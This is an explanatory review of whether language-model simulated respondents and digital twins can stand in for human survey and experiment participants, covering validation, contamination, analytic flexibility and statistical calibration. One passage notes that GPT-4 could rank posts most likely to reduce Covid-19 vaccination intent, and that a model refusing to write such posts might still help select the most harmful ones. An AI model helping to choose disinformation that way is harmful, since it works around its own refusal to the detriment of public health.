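These strengths and weaknesses make the forecasts suitable for choosing what to test on people. A campaign with twenty possible messages and money to test three can use them to pick promising ones, then measure the size of their effects in the human experiment. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested uses of this kind, including pilot testing, selecting interventions and identifying published effects that need replication.

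Even a modest correlation helps. If the true effects of twenty messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best is on average 1.87$\sigma$ better than a typical one. Choosing the message with the highest forecast captures a share of this equal to the correlation *r* between forecasts and true effects:

$$\text{expected gain} = 1.87\,r\,\sigma$$

With *r* = 0.4, the chosen message is on average 0.75$\sigma$ better than one picked at random. Doubling every forecast would not change which message is chosen.

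A researcher looking for an exceptionally successful treatment may do better to rank treatments by the upper end of their forecast effects than by the average. In Vivalt's data, switching from the average to the 90th percentile replaced between 23.5 and 55.6 per cent of the treatments in the top tenth, depending on the model and sample. A treatment with a modest expected effect but a wide range of possible effects may be worth testing because its result is hard to predict.

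Using simulated effects to decide how many people to recruit is much riskier, as Bisbee and colleagues showed with an example of planning a survey. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the carbon tax article's effect of 0.12 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 1,090 people per group. A researcher who relied on a simulation that doubled the effect would recruit only 273 per group and have a 29 per cent chance of detecting the actual effect.

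Training models on human results can also improve their predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions were 36 per cent better aligned with the distribution of human answers in studies it had not been trained on. Training on some conditions of a study improved predictions for its other conditions by 71 per cent, which suggests that researchers could test a few messages on people and train a model on the answers to predict responses to the other messages.

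The same ability can help people who want to mislead. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing collection.

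## What agreement between group averages can show

Most successes of simulated respondents are similarities between averages. One of the best known concerns moral judgement. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car, from very immoral to very moral. People had already rated the same scenarios for five earlier papers. Across the scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings.

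Dillion and colleagues call this result "just one anecdote" and point out that language models reproduce average judgements better than the variation between people. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that the correlation is impressive but does not support replacing people to any interesting degree.

The table compares this result with others at the four levels of agreement. A dash means there is no comparable figure at that level, and "no counterparts" means the personas did not represent particular people.

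| Study | Domain | Averages | Spread | Relations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues | Moral judgement | r = 0.95 across scenarios | – | – | – |
| Argyle and colleagues | Votes | Republican share off by 1 to 6 points | Follows from the average | Typical error a third of the average human value | 85–89% of votes correct |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Feelings towards groups | Within one standard deviation | 40% as variable as people | 48% of coefficients differ | – |
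| de Winter and colleagues | Personality, 10 items | r = 0.93 across items | – | Clear five-trait structure, but some wrong signs between traits | No counterparts |
| Pengda Wang and colleagues | Personality, 60 items | Items off by 0.33 to 0.62 points | Little or negative relation to human spread across items | Traits correlate at 0.35–0.62 (people 0.28) | No counterparts |
| Liu, Bhandari and Pardos | Algebra items, GPT-3.5 | r = 0.87 for order of difficulty | Ability varies too little | – | No counterparts |
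| Morris and colleagues | Opinion polls | Off by 6.6 points | – | Party differences too small | No counterparts |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Effects of messages | r = 0.85, but effects about twice too large | – | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues | New studies, digital twins | – | Too narrow for 94% of outcomes | – | r = 0.20 |
| *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* | Social attitudes, digital twins | Off by 0.16 standard deviations | 87% of human standard deviation | Items correlate at 0.21 (people 0.12) | 73% of answers correct (people themselves 80%) |

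The table's rows use different measures, so figures are best compared within a row. Agreement is usually closer for averages than for spread or relations between variables. The votes are an exception, largely because a person's party predicts the vote so well. The twins in the last row drew on a two-hour interview and survey answers. When the same model was given only demographic facts, its averages were off by 0.31 standard deviations and its items correlated at 0.36, three times the human figure.

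### Errors that averages hide

A correlation between averages, like one between effects, does not detect errors of scale. If people average 2.5, 3 and 3.5 on three items and simulated respondents average 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, even though the simulated averages differ from the human averages by a mean of 0.33 points.

A model's moral judgements can also correlate closely with people's average judgements without matching them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings of 30 moral scenarios on a scale from −4 to 4. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with them at 0.99. In the published averages, however, the model's ratings typically differed from the human ones by 0.9 points and were more extreme for 29 of the 30 scenarios.

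The correlation of 0.99 is also easier to reach than it sounds. People gave the 16 good acts averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad acts averages between −2.0 and −3.5, with nothing in between. Giving every good act one rating and every bad act another would also produce a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had almost no correlation with the human ones among the good acts (−0.1), and a correlation of about 0.6 among the bad acts. Dillion and colleagues' 0.95 was harder to achieve because the full set of 464 scenarios included milder acts, but it too must come partly from telling good acts from bad ones.

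Simulated respondents can also have the same average as people while varying less in their answers. If people spread themselves evenly over the answers 1 to 5 and the simulated respondents all answer 3, both groups average 3.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found that some survey answers were missing entirely from simulated samples. The study gave panels of up to 500 simulated respondents questions that allowed several options to be ticked. In 66 of 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated respondent ticked the option. On a question about recent life events, 22 per cent of real Americans had visited an emergency room, but in two of the five models no simulated respondent had. An average error hides such gaps because omitting an option that 3 per cent of people choose produces an error of only 3 percentage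 points for that option.

A narrow spread of answers inflates standardised effects. If a message raises the average answer by 0.2 points, the standardised effect is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1.0, but 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.4.

In the five published experiments that the digital twins took part in, the narrow spread of their answers only partly explained the exaggerated effects. With Claude Opus 5.5, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one for twins with only demographic facts, and 4.9 times for twins with interviews and survey answers. The newer model did not reduce the exaggeration, which for twins with only interviews was 5.2 times with Opus 5.5 and 3.3 times with GPT-4o. In one experiment, where people showed almost no effect (*d* = 0.04), the demographic twins showed a significant positive effect and the twins built from survey answers a significant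 negative one.

More simulated respondents reduce random error but not bias. Suppose a model's answers are 0.3 points too high on average and have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 answers, the standard error is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, so the result looks extremely precise. The typical error is still

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.005^2} \approx 0.30$$

If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average of twelve randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.29. That average would typically be at least as close to the truth as the average of the 10,000 simulated respondents.

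Even the small standard error underestimates the uncertainty if many respondents are near-copies. Doudkin's personas had only four characteristics, so a panel of 500 contained between 57 and 120 different prompts. Treating all 500 as independent made the confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should have been. Pooling different models doesn't solve the problem. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged their 37 models' answers for each simulated employee, the result resembled the human sample less than any single model's answers did, because averaging removed much of the variation between respondents.

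Even a small share of wrong answers can distort estimated relationships if the errors differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model sorted texts into two categories with 90 per cent accuracy. Regressions on its labels gave estimates that were off by about 30 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

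Finally, a model can match published percentages without simulating anyone. Doudkin asked the same models what share of the population would choose each option. This direct question was more accurate than the simulated panels in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.3 points against 12.4. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of choices lowered the panels' error to 5.3 points. Doudkin concludes that agreement with published percentages is no evidence that a model simulates individuals. This conclusion is more credible because it goes against the interests of Doudkin's employer, a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels.

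### Three explanations for agreement

A model's averages could match people's because its training data contained the items or the published results. They could match because the model can work out what the items mean, which is enough to predict that nearly everyone condemns cruelty to children. Or the model may have learned how people differ from one another, and the right averages may follow from a realistic population. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results:

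| Test | Memorised items or results | Meaning of the items | Knowledge of how people differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items without published answers | Agreement disappears | Averages still agree | Averages, spread and relations agree |
| A few changed words that reverse the meaning | Answers stay the same | Answers change as people's do | Answers change as people's do |
| One changed fact in the persona | Answers follow published group differences at most | Little change | Answers shift as they differ between real groups |
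| One person's answers to new questions | No better than the commonest answer | No better than the commonest answer | Better than the commonest answer |

Dillion and colleagues checked for memorisation. The online post *how are those ai participants doing anyway* explains that they gave GPT-3.5 the beginning of a scenario and compared the model's continuation with the original. The two differed, but this rules out only word-for-word recall. The model might still have learned from other texts how people judge acts like those in the scenarios.

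Personality questionnaires are more widely available. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular ones. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models wrote sentences with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item. A definition of the trait alone scores 0.32, so most models showed little sign of knowing the exact items. When the researchers hid the most important word in an item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79 per cent of the time.

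The models named the trait that an item measures almost perfectly, with an average F1-score of 0.94. Han and colleagues count this as a sign of contamination, but it is weak evidence, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that an item about being talkative measures it. GPT-5's success with the hidden words is harder to explain this way.

Recall doesn't seem to explain much of the agreement on less famous questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could reproduce at most 4.7 per cent of the workplace items word for word and models with better recall did not resemble the employees more closely.

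A model may also recognise an experiment without having memorised its text. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies, and they correctly inferred the aim in 65 per cent of cases. But recognising a study does not guarantee that a model will reproduce the human result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested two models on a game about trusting another player with money. Both usually recognised the study but failed to reproduce how people play. It also tested them on a well-known effect in which people call a harmful side effect intentional but a helpful one unintentional. One model identified the study every time and the other in only 5 per cent of runs, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly.

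Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the models' moral judgements depended on the meaning of the scenarios or on their wording. They changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, in each of the 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard to shame him now did so to shave him. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered scenarios. They also collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

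| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers were absurd. It rated closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour at −3.5 and on an elderly mosquito at −3.3, while people rated the mosquito case at 1.2. The model also strongly approved of paying off debts before buying food for one's children (3.8), while people were close to neutral (−0.3).

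Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar wording, not to similar meaning. The experiment supports this best for the two GPT models, whose ratings barely changed. Llama and CENTAUR changed their ratings about half as much as people did, so they must have responded to some of the new meanings. The alterations also removed the obvious division between good and bad acts, so the correlations would probably have fallen somewhat even for a model that interpreted every scenario correctly. All four models are old, and newer ones, which reason much better, might well notice the changes in meaning.

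### Changing one fact about a person

The best evidence that models have learned something about how people differ comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who changed only one fact at a time about each simulated employee. Turning a manager into an ordinary employee, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, almost always in the right direction. The real difference between these groups was 0.46. Changing the employee's education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though the sample included only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly.

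Doudkin similarly found that models could predict, to some extent, which of 30 demographic groups of Americans would choose an answer option more often, but not accurately how often. For a typical option, the simulated differences between groups correlated with the real ones at 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for another. These correlations are somewhat inflated because Doudkin chose groups that differed widely. The simulated percentages were off by 6.1 and 5.1 points, which was worse than giving every group the national percentages (4.9 points).

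Knowledge of how people differ becomes more useful when more is known about each person. On the General Social Survey, twins given interviews and survey answers were about as accurate as a conventional statistical method that used demographics and survey answers. But that method was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which the twins never received. The twins' accuracy would be hard to achieve from the meaning of the questions alone.

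The meaning of the items explains much of the agreement between item averages, and models have also learned some group differences. They may also have memorised the results wherever the answers were public before training.

### Which people the averages resemble

Dillion and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated above 0.93 with those of men, women and different age groups. They probably compared one set of model ratings with every group, in which case the high correlations mainly show that the groups agreed with one another about these scenarios. The correlations do not show that the model could reproduce a disagreement between groups.

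*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each and compared the results with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The study also measured GPT's similarity to each country by correlating its average answers with the national averages. This similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased (r = −0.70 across 49 countries).

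Atari and colleagues describe this as a bias towards people who are WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). They think the most likely cause is that such people wrote most of the training text. Similarity also rose with national income per person (0.85) and with the share of people online (0.69), so the study cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of wealth and internet access.

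The study measured GPT's default answers and did not ask it to respond as an Ethiopian or a Pakistani. A persona might bring its answers closer to those of people in these countries, but a researcher would need data from those countries to find out. GPT also differed from all 65 countries on some dimensions, so its answers are not simply American.

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, likewise found answers that resembled no group. On a personality questionnaire, ChatGPT was more agreeable than liberals, moderates and conservatives. They also gave GPT-3.5 a new questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller, and the moral values were related to one another in substantially different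 ways. However, the researchers repeated one prompt, which they compare to asking the same participant again and again, so the variance figures are weak evidence about samples with varied personas.

### Whether a model represents human psychology

What counts as a model of human psychology is partly a philosophical question. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) contrasts two views. On the first, a system whose workings nobody understands can still serve as a scientific model if its predictions are reliable. On the second, the system's internal processes must also correspond to human ones in some relevant way, because faulty processes can produce correct predictions.

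The Gaussian copula is a problem for the first view. Data generated by this statistical routine resembled the Lithuanian employees' data as closely as the best language model's did, but nobody would call the routine a model of the mind. A defender of the first view could correctly reply that a language model, unlike a copula, can answer questions that nobody has been asked before. The test that matters is therefore how well the language model does on new questions.

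Harding and colleagues argue that researchers cannot judge such success without testing people. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral scenario, people might answer the same way, or the model might have reacted to a detail that people would ignore. A researcher who had only GPT-4o-mini's answers might have concluded that people strongly disapprove of shutting out mosquitoes. The model's success on earlier scenarios would not have revealed the mistake, because its answers to those correlated with people's at 0.99.

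They also note that moral opinions change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to gay rights did in the 2000s. A model's training text comes from a fixed period, so even a perfect simulation would go out of date. Xie and Qiu point out that chatbots also receive further training in how to answer. A chatbot's answer to a moral question may therefore differ from what its original training text would lead it to predict about people.

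A match between the average questionnaire answers of a language model and those of people cannot show that the two are similar internally, because very different processes can produce the same averages. Such similarities may still exist, and some researchers look for them by comparing activity inside a model with recordings of brain activity.

### When averages are enough

Many practical tasks don't require a model of the mind, or even realistic simulated individuals. Dillion and colleagues suggest using language models to try out half-formed ideas, test draft items and provide a further check on human results. They think a model's answers should change a researcher's expectations only slightly. Harding and colleagues don't object to this, and write that if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burning as morally good, that is a small reason to expect that some people would agree.

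They do object to part of the proposal about draft items. One purpose of a pilot study is to discover whether people misunderstand a question, and language models process text too well to misread questions the way people do. A model could still point out an ambiguous phrase if asked, but its own answers would not show how many people would misread it.

Averages can also be enough for choosing between options, such as messages a campaign might test, because only the order matters. The order has to be right even among similar options, though. GPT-4o-mini's ratings would have helped a researcher pick ten clearly good and ten clearly bad acts for an experiment, but would have been useless for ranking the good acts from mildly to highly admirable.

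## How researchers' choices and human checks affect the conclusions

Researchers with the same question can reach different conclusions about simulated respondents just because they set up their simulations differently. They must choose a model, a temperature, the facts in the personas and how to present the survey items. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices matter.

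### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

Cummins started with 85 people who had answered two questionnaires in an earlier study. One had six items on belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve. The other asked for "gut feelings" towards African Americans and European Americans, and the difference between the two ratings measured a preference. Cummins simulated the same 85 people with every combination of four choices:

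- *Model*: nine models, from GPT-3.5 to small versions of GPT-5.
- *Temperature or reasoning effort*: four temperatures from 0 to 1.5 for five of the models, and low or high reasoning effort for the other four.
- *Persona*: no facts about the person, only age and gender, or extensive background facts.
- *Format*: all eight items in one prompt, one questionnaire per prompt, or one item per prompt.

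This makes 28 combinations of model and setting. Combining each with three kinds of persona and three formats gives 252 configurations, any of which a researcher could defend.

None ranked individuals well. The correlation between people's real and simulated scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.36 for belief in a just world and from −0.25 to 0.32 for gut feelings. Extensive background facts generally helped, but not much.

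The correlation between the two questionnaires varied even more. Among human respondents, it was 0.26, so people who believed more strongly in a just world tended to have higher preference scores. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so one researcher could have reported a strong positive relation and another a moderate negative one. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with extensive facts and one item per prompt, and gave a correlation of 0.24. With the other settings unchanged, a temperature of 0 gave 0.17, 0.5 gave 0.00 and 1.5 gave −0.18.

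These four results show no steady trend, and some of the variation is probably due to chance, since a correlation based on 85 cases has a standard error of about 0.1. But chance cannot explain the full range, because if all the configurations had the same underlying correlation, equal to their average of 0.21, the results would typically have fallen between about −0.1 and 0.5. The human correlation is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so the "most accurate" configuration may not be closest to the true human correlation.

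Cummins also measured how far simulated scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human scores. For belief in a just world, this distance averaged 19 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 3 per cent between two samples drawn from the human data. For gut feelings, the figures were 7 and 2 per cent.

### Why no configuration was best

Cummins checked whether configurations that did well on one measure also did well on the others, so that researchers could use one for everything. Configurations that ranked people better on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other (r = 0.40). But how well a configuration matched the distribution of one questionnaire was not significantly correlated with how well it matched that of the other (r = 0.12). By Cummins's definitions, configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world had slightly larger errors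 in the relation between the questionnaires (r = 0.27).

The measures probably conflict because they assess different things. For example, raising the temperature can widen a distribution that is too narrow, but the added randomness makes it harder to tell individuals apart.

Cummins's second study revisited Argyle and colleagues' third, in which GPT-3 had filled in missing answers to political questions. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a paper could have reported either figure as the fidelity of silicon samples, depending on the configuration used.

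Trying many configurations and reporting the best one makes the problem worse. If simulated scores contained no information about the 85 people, the best of 247 independent attempts would still reach a correlation of about 0.3 by luck. Cummins tested 247 usable configurations for belief in a just world, and the best reached 0.36, only a little higher. The benefit of background facts suggests that the results were not pure luck, but the top configuration would probably do worse on new people.

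One remedy is to choose the configuration using one part of the human data and measure its accuracy on another. Hullman and colleagues describe such a design by Manning and Horton, who defined a finite set of scenarios and tested a random sample of them on people. They used one part of the sample to choose prompts and another to measure accuracy. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set within a known margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

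Cummins recommends plotting the results of all reasonable configurations together, so readers can see which choices matter. Preregistration would also help if researchers listed the configurations they had tried and rejected. Cummins warns against relying on intuitions about people to decide which choices matter, because details a person would ignore, such as question formatting, can change a model's answers.

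The nine models are no longer current, so the exact ranges may not hold today. Cummins also varied only four of the seven kinds of choice the paper lists. The others include whether to explain what a questionnaire measures, whether to combine several models, and whether to rescale the answers.

### Samples that repeat themselves

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested whether repeating a simulation is a good check on it, using a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat. According to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the blog of a German research centre (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), they ran the survey in three weekly waves and collected 21 simulated data sets and three human ones. The simulated answers came from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and the study included 123 variables and 11,648 observations.

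They generated simulated respondents in three ways and calculated how often results passed a test of consistency between waves:

| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Whole batch from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The third method was about as consistent as the human samples. But average agreement with people stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency.

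Repeating a simulation reveals only the errors that change from one run to the next. If simulated shoppers rate a vegetable burger at 4.2 every week and people rate it at 3.4, the simulation is consistent but 0.8 points too high. Simulating more shoppers does not reduce this kind of bias.

Consistency also depended on the type of result. Demographic facts and broad preferences were fairly stable, while perceptions of products, multi-item scales and relations between variables were less stable. Psychologists are often most interested in these less stable results.

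### How common the problems are

Reviews suggest that these problems also occur in other studies. *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models*, a review of 182 studies, identifies four basic problems that affect many kinds of simulation: thinking that differs from people's, distorted answers, answers that are more believable than accurate, and contamination by data the model has already seen. It recommends treating simulated participants as rough guides that can supplement human research.

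*Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups well and found that only 29 per cent reached positive conclusions. This is not a success rate for simulation, because the papers used different tests and standards, and some configurations were presumably better than others.

Some studies do not define their target clearly enough for anyone to judge whether the simulation succeeded. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas and were published from 2023 to 2025, found that many did not properly specify their target population. Only 35 per cent discussed whether their personas were representative.

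### Heuristic validation

Most researchers validate a simulation by showing that it resembles human data. They might compare averages, check whether an experiment gives the same result, or ask judges to tell simulated answers from human ones. If the match is good, they use the simulation for related questions that no one has put to people. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. For instance, researchers found that models reproduced the main effects in trust games, and proposed using the models to study human trust more broadly.

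The weak point is assuming that results on the tested questions will hold for new ones. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and other economists, set out two conditions under which a researcher could safely replace human answers with simulated ones.

The first condition is that the model's training data contain none of the questions in the research area. Otherwise the model may do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. Most companies don't publish their training data, so a researcher would need either a model with open training data or questions written after the model's training ended. Drawing a random sample from a fixed set of scenarios, as in Manning and Horton's design, avoids this problem for estimates of accuracy.

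The second condition is that the model's errors do not disturb the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, as even small errors can if they differ between groups. Suppose the researcher wants to know how much more one party's supporters give to charity than the other's, and each group makes up half the sample. For a variable *Z* that marks the party and an error $\varepsilon$ in the simulated donation, the bias in the estimated difference is

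$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the simulated donations are $1 too high for one party and $1 too low for the other, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $2. If the true difference is $2, the simulated difference would be either $4 or zero.

To confirm that the second condition holds for a new question, a researcher would already need to know how people answer it, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

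### Statistical calibration

The alternative is to accept that the simulated answers are biased and measure the bias on the new question itself. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. The researcher puts the question to a fairly small sample of people, simulates each of them, and also simulates a much larger sample from the same population. The matched pairs of human and simulated answers show how far off the simulation is:

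$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{s}_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar{h} - \bar{s}_{\text{matched}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{large}}$ is the average of the large simulated sample, $\bar{h}$ is the average of the people's real answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{matched}}$ is the average of the answers simulated for those same people.

If the large simulated sample averages 3.8 on a five-point item, and human answers average 0.4 points lower than simulated ones in 200 matched cases, the corrected estimate is 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4.

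The simulation contributes less to the estimate than the formula makes it seem. If the 200 people averaged 3.35, that would be the estimate without any simulation. If their simulated counterparts averaged 3.75, 0.05 points lower than the large simulated sample, that would suggest that the 200 people happened to include slightly too many with low scores. The correction would then raise the estimate by 0.05 points, to 3.40.

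The correction removes the simulation's bias on average, even if the simulation is poor, but it can also add noise. A method called prediction-powered inference therefore gives the adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{h} + \lambda\left(\bar{s}_{\text{large}} - \bar{s}_{\text{matched}}\right)$$

With $\lambda$ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with $\lambda$ = 0 the researcher ignores the simulation. The best $\lambda$ depends on *r*, the correlation across people between the human and simulated answers. If the number of simulated answers is unlimited, the best $\lambda$ is *r* times the standard deviation of the human answers, divided by the standard deviation of the simulated answers.

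### How many people a simulation can replace

With unlimited simulated answers and the best weight, calibration multiplies the variance of the estimated average by

$$1 - r^2$$

The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of people, so adding an unlimited number of simulated answers to a sample of $n$ people makes the average as precise as one from $n/(1 - r^2)$ people. For digital twins on new questions, the average correlation is *r* = 0.20, so $1 - r^2$ is 0.96. The sample of 200 people then gives the same precision as about 208 people, a gain of only eight.

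| Correlation across people | Remaining variance | 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 208 |
| 0.40 | 84% | 238 |
| 0.60 | 64% | 313 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 556 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 1,053 |

The savings are large only when correlations are well above those found in most studies of individuals. A high correlation between item averages, such as the 0.95 for moral scenarios, does not imply large savings. If every simulated respondent gives the same answer to an item, the item's average may be exactly right, but the large and matched simulated samples have the same average, so the adjustment is zero.

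The weight given to the correction also matters. If the simulated answers are half as spread out as the human ones and *r* is 0.20, the best weight is 0.4, which gives an estimate of 3.37 in the example. Applying the full correction of 0.05 would make the estimate only as precise as one from about 190 people without the simulation, so the researcher would have done better using the 200 people's answers alone.

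Results from real studies fit the formula. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human ones, a gain of about 13 per cent. For a simple average, that gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, applied calibration to a survey of Americans' diets and to Pew's American Trends Panel. They report that as few as 100 human answers, about 1 per cent of a full survey, were enough to bring the bias of the estimates below 5 per cent. However, a random sample of 100 people already has no systematic bias, only a large chance error. The effective sample size is therefore a better measure of the benefit. It rose by up to 14 per cent, which means that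 100 people with calibration gave estimates about as precise as at most 114 people would without it.

Better models could improve these figures, but only up to a point, because people do not answer consistently and their opinion on one issue may reveal little about their opinion on another. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains when models classify texts or images, where human judges agree more.

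Whether the saving is worthwhile also depends on the size and cost of the study. Few researchers would build a simulation to save eight participants, but a 4 per cent gain in a health survey of 10,000 people is equivalent to more than 400 interviews.

### What calibration does not correct

Calibration corrects an estimate but leaves the simulated answers unchanged. The data set that gave an average of 3.8 still has the same narrow spread and the same wrong relations between items. A researcher who wants a correlation or a regression coefficient has to calibrate it separately, which the method allows.

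A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for subgroups. Suppose the average difference is −0.4 overall, but −0.7 among people under 40 and −0.1 among an equal number of older people. Applying −0.4 to both groups gives the right overall average but leaves each group off by 0.3 points. Ludwig and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts the error from each person's characteristics, but a sample of 200 people would provide only 100 in each age group for estimating it.

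The method also assumes that the human and simulated samples represent the same population. If the 200 people are psychology students, calibration moves the estimate towards what psychology students think, even if the personas are representative. Statisticians have developed versions that reweight unrepresentative human samples, but these need a good model of either who took part or how people answer.

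### Which uses each kind of validation permits

Simulated data can be useful for some purposes even if it does not match people's answers. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests having a language model generate data under different assumptions before a study begins. The simulated answers must be possible but need not be likely. A researcher could use them to check whether the planned analysis would still work if the effect were half as large as expected or existed only in some people.

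Heuristic validation is enough for exploratory work whose results are then tested on human participants, such as choosing which of twenty messages to test or which published findings to replicate. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher wastes some effort or misses a good idea, but the human study prevents a false conclusion.

Cui and colleagues found that language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects in human studies. Hullman and colleagues report that the same models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true and a researcher keeps those with a significant simulated effect. At these highest rates, about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones would remain, so the share of true ones would still be about 10 per cent. Some of the human studies may have been too small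 to detect real effects, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. Still, a researcher would do better to rank the simulated effects by size than to count the significant ones.

The ranking is least reliable when the real effects are small. In four experiments on situations such as bargaining over a mug, Manning and colleagues found that simulated estimates had the right sign for 10 of 12 effects. The two with the wrong sign were smaller effects, and social scientists study many effects of that size.

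Confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and draws a conclusion about people, requires statistical calibration or an ordinary human sample. With calibration, researchers can report a valid confidence interval for an average, treatment effect or regression coefficient if the human sample is large enough and the method's assumptions hold. The method is reliable over many samples, but a single estimate can still be wrong, as in any survey.

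Neither approach justifies conclusions about people researchers cannot survey, such as past generations. Without these people's answers, researchers cannot measure the bias, and similarity on other questions does not show how large it is. Cummins adds that if researchers can't find a reliable configuration for typical research participants, they are even less likely to find one for groups that the training data represent poorly.

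### Testing a new model

Validation applies to a particular model, prompt and set of questions, and it may not hold if the model changes. In the example, the simulated average was 0.4 points too high. If a newer model averaged 3.5 for the same personas, a researcher who kept the old correction would report 3.1, which is further from the real average of 3.4 than the uncorrected figure.

Researchers also cannot assume that a newer model will answer more like people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no steady improvement across releases. After Verasight switched to GPT-5 for its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points.

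A newer model can also seem more accurate than it is when researchers reuse an old test, because its training data may include human results published since the test was first used. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping some of the human data private.

A researcher who has kept the answers of the 200 people can test a new model without recruiting new participants, by simulating the same people with that model and recalculating the difference. This works well as long as the answers have stayed out of the training data and opinions have not changed since people gave them. Cummins used dated versions of the commercial models, such as the GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024, so other researchers can tell exactly which model produced each result.
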